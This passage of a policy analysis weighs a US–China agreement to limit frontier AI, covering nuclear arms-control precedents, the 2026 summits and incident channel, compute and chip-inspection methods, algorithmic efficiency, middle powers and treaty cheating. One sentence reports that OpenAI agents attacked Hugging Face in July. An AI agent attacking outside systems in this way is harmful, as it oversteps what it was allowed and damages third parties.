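Rough equality therefore seems to matter as much as having few parties. The United States and China are fairly close in the quality of their models but far apart in compute. A cap on model capability would let Chinese developers catch up, so Washington would lose its lead. A freeze on each country's compute would preserve the American lead, and Beijing would object for the same reason Moscow did in 1964.

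Nuclear weapons also spread more slowly than people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine do now. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are hard to make, and governments worked to keep them scarce. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts sales of nuclear equipment. These controls did not stop Pakistan, which built centrifuges from designs that the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan had taken from the Netherlands.

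A two-party agreement can become harder to renew when a third power grows. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Trump wants the next negotiations to include China, according to Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China has long resisted, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. An AI agreement could face the same problem if developers in a third country approached the frontier.

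### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was easy to promise because neither government had said it wanted AI to make that decision, and the statement included no inspections. Officials from the two countries had met in Geneva that May to discuss AI risks.

Under Trump, the US and China have tied talks about AI to talks about trade. China's Commerce Ministry announced that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then visited the White House and said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. He did not specify any rules, according to EdexLive's *Donald Trump and Xi Jinping place superintelligence and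 human control over AI*.

At the September summit, the United States and China agreed to keep talking and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* gives the Chinese Foreign Ministry's version. The table compares what each side has said about the two autumn summits.

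| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November; a channel for incidents | A dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November; a channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans must be involved in military decisions, according to the Treasury secretary in a television interview | More cooperation on AI; Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for human control |

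The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", so the dialogue's title doesn't mean the two governments are negotiating over superintelligence in the usual sense. China's Foreign Ministry said it respected the American wording but did not adopt it.

An incident channel could prevent a serious misunderstanding. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Beijing might have taken it for an attack by the US government. A quick explanation would help if Beijing believed it. The White House and the Kremlin set up their hotline for similar reasons in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but it did not limit any weapons. The White House announcement doesn't specify which incidents the governments must report or how much they must reveal.

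On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to use an exchange promised for that month to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Korea Times had interpreted the promised exchange as the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, but news reports of that meeting describe no separate session on testing.

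The main result Bessent announced was an understanding about military AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes it. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays the closest Chinese text, Xinhua's summary of Xi's remarks, which mentions human control of AI but not military decisions.

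Bessent's description is also ambiguous. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that chooses and attacks a single truck on its own would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

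Neither government has agreed to slow frontier development. After the September summit Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also said he didn't want to open American AI to China while leading by "at least a year" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). A year is nearly twice the lead that independent measurements suggest. In November he spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations for safety purposes" but repeated that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*).

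Trade officials have handled much of this work, so a trade dispute could interrupt it. The trade truce runs out in January, and China has threatened countermeasures against November's chip rule, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China has let a dispute interrupt arms control before, when it suspended nuclear arms talks in July 2024 because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan. The next chance for progress is a fourth meeting between Trump and Xi, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

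### What inspectors could check

Nuclear inspectors mostly count things. Under the 1972 agreement, each side used satellites to count the other's missile silos. New START later allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year, during which inspectors could count a missile's warheads without seeing how they worked.

Large data centres are the easiest part of AI to monitor. An H100 chip and its share of the cooling and other equipment use about 1.4 kilowatts, so 50,000 chips need about 70 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American homes. Satellites can photograph the large power lines and cooling equipment that a site this size needs, but the photographs don't show what the chips are doing.

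Counting chips is harder, mainly because it is difficult to find the ones that countries already have. Sales records from the few companies that make chips would help. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The difference is enough for 26 training runs with 50,000 chips each. Even if inspectors checked every chip that China declared, they might not know whether it had declared them all.

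For declared chips, inspectors could use random samples. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a record of the model they were training. A developer would hand over a log of its training runs, and inspectors would check that the saved records matched. If a developer secretly used 5 per cent of its chips for a banned run, a random check of 60 chips would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them:

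1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

This works for 10,000 chips or a million, but only if developers can't falsify the records. It would also require access to training logs, which companies and governments have reason to refuse because the logs contain some of their most valuable secrets. Trump's reluctance to open American AI to China would be an obstacle even if he wanted an agreement.

Reinforcement learning makes monitoring harder because much of the work is a model attempting problems, which many separate groups of chips can do at once. A developer could spread part of a banned project over several smaller sites, each of which might look like an ordinary data centre running models for customers.

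Inspectors would have little chance of finding some violations. A researcher can test a new training method on a few chips, and a thief can carry a model's weights out of a building on a small drive. Whoever ends up with the weights can copy them as often as they like, which they couldn't do with a stolen warhead. Inspectors could also judge how seriously a company took safety only from indirect evidence, such as its staff, test results and release dates.

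An agreement could start with promises that are easier to check, such as declaring every data centre above a certain size. Rendall and colleagues ask whether states would accept enough monitoring to verify a limit on superintelligence, and suggest that advanced AI could help with the monitoring. That might reassure both sides if they could trust the same AI, but China would have reason to distrust an American model.

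### How long would two signatures be enough?

An agreement between two countries would work only while others could not reach the level of capability it prohibited. Better training methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months.

Suppose a limit forbids a model that takes 50,000 H100s to train today. The table shows how many chips the same model would need later if the halving continued at that pace or at half that pace.

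| Years after the agreement | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 6,250 | 17,700 |
| 4 | 780 | 6,250 |
| 6 | 98 | 2,200 |

At the faster pace, the banned model would need about 780 H100s after four years. They would use roughly one megawatt, so a developer could hide them in an ordinary commercial building. That number is close to the limit of about 750 in the American rule on rented chips, which shows how quickly a threshold can become outdated.

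These figures are only an illustration, because past progress may not continue and a new developer would need skilled researchers and good data besides compute. The agreement might slow the spread, because developers discover better methods partly through large experiments. But Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run, better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

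This trend has no close equivalent in nuclear weapons. Centrifuges made it cheaper to enrich uranium, but a bomb still needs kilograms of material that inspectors can look for.

Open weights would shorten the time further. If a model just below the limit were published, a country that wanted to break the agreement could download and improve it instead of training one from scratch. The best open-weight models are only four to six months behind the frontier. Negotiators would therefore have to restrict the publication of models near the limit as well as the training of models above it.

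That restriction would fall mostly on Chinese companies, since they publish the best open-weight models. It would also hurt countries that rely on those models. Beijing might demand something in return, such as more access to chips, but this would give Chinese developers more of the compute that the agreement was meant to control.

An agreement that held for four years could still be worth having. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States and China could cooperate on safety research even if they couldn't agree on limits, because whoever built superintelligence first would then be more likely to know how to control it.

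### Countries outside the deal

Some middle powers could help enforce an agreement because they control parts of the chip supply. The United States can already block most sales to China, but it could not be expected to enforce the rules against itself. If American companies broke the agreement, the Netherlands could stop supplying lithography machines to the factories that make their chips, and South Korea could withhold memory chips. Both countries depend on American protection, so they would probably act only together, if at all.

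Companies could evade the rules by working in other countries. November's chip rule, which is aimed at Chinese companies, exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. A limit on frontier training would need to cover American companies abroad too, or one of them could move a forbidden project to Malaysia.

Host countries might not accept rules made by two others. India has never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers unfair because it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and bars everyone else from having them. An AI agreement that let American and Chinese companies keep the best models and stopped anyone else from building them would invite the same complaint.

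China has tried to appeal to countries with this concern. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The proposal emphasised wider access to AI and common rules. Wider access could win support from countries that a two-power deal would leave out. But it would also make frontier AI harder to limit, because a limit depends on keeping the most dangerous capabilities from spreading.

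Middle powers have also discussed acting without the United States or China. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in January 2026 that his country was working with other democracies on AI so that it wouldn't have to choose between dominant states and giant technology companies. In 2025, Alex Amadori and colleagues proposed a more ambitious plan, in which a coalition of middle powers would agree not to build superintelligence and use trade and export restrictions to press the United States and China to do the same.

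The coalition would have real leverage if it included the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, but its members would have to risk their own access to American chips, software and military protection. Promising not to host unlicensed frontier training would be much less risky for them, and would remove one of the easiest ways to evade a two-power agreement.

Middle powers could also supply inspectors. Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and South Korea were founding members of an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, and Britain's institute has tested both American and Chinese models. China might still object to British inspectors because Britain works closely with the United States, but Singaporean inspectors could be easier for both sides to accept.

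### Would talks reward delay or cheating?

Opponents of a pause argue that China would use it to catch up. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to Alibaba's $53 billion investment plan as evidence that Chinese companies would keep going. This is a reason to make an American limit depend on a Chinese one, but it doesn't show that a mutual limit would fail.

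Negotiations alone do little to weaken the leader's position if its companies keep working during them. The greater danger is that a government makes concessions to keep the talks going. Trump said just before the Shenzhen summit that he didn't want to "insult China", and American media reported that he had put off tougher chip limits, according to HeadTopics. But his administration still tightened the controls, issuing the rule on rented chips three days before he met Xi.

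Past agreements give rival countries reason to distrust each other. In 2015 Xi promised President Obama that China would not steal commercial secrets by hacking. Chinese intrusions seemed to fall for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty did not provide for inspections. China could reply that the United States withdrew from its nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, even though inspectors had found that Iran was complying.

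These cases are good reasons not to rely on promises that nobody can check. They are weaker evidence against a limit on large data centres, where a violation would be easier to see. An agreement on such a limit would still need inspections frequent enough to catch a training run before it finished. With yearly inspections, a banned three-month run could finish nine months before inspectors arrived.

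Employees might notice violations that inspectors missed. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Their concern deserves weight because they know more than outsiders about their employers' unreleased models, and many would lose money if those companies fell behind. But they have no special knowledge of what Beijing would do. Open letters also have a weak record of changing what companies do. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, and the leading companies carried on.

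Besides signing letters, employees can refuse to work on a banned project or tell inspectors about it. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's secret nuclear site, gave photographs of it to a British newspaper in 1986, and Israel imprisoned him for 18 years. An AI agreement could require both governments to protect people who report violations. Washington would have little reason to trust Beijing's promise to do so, and would probably still learn less from Chinese employees than Beijing could from American ones.
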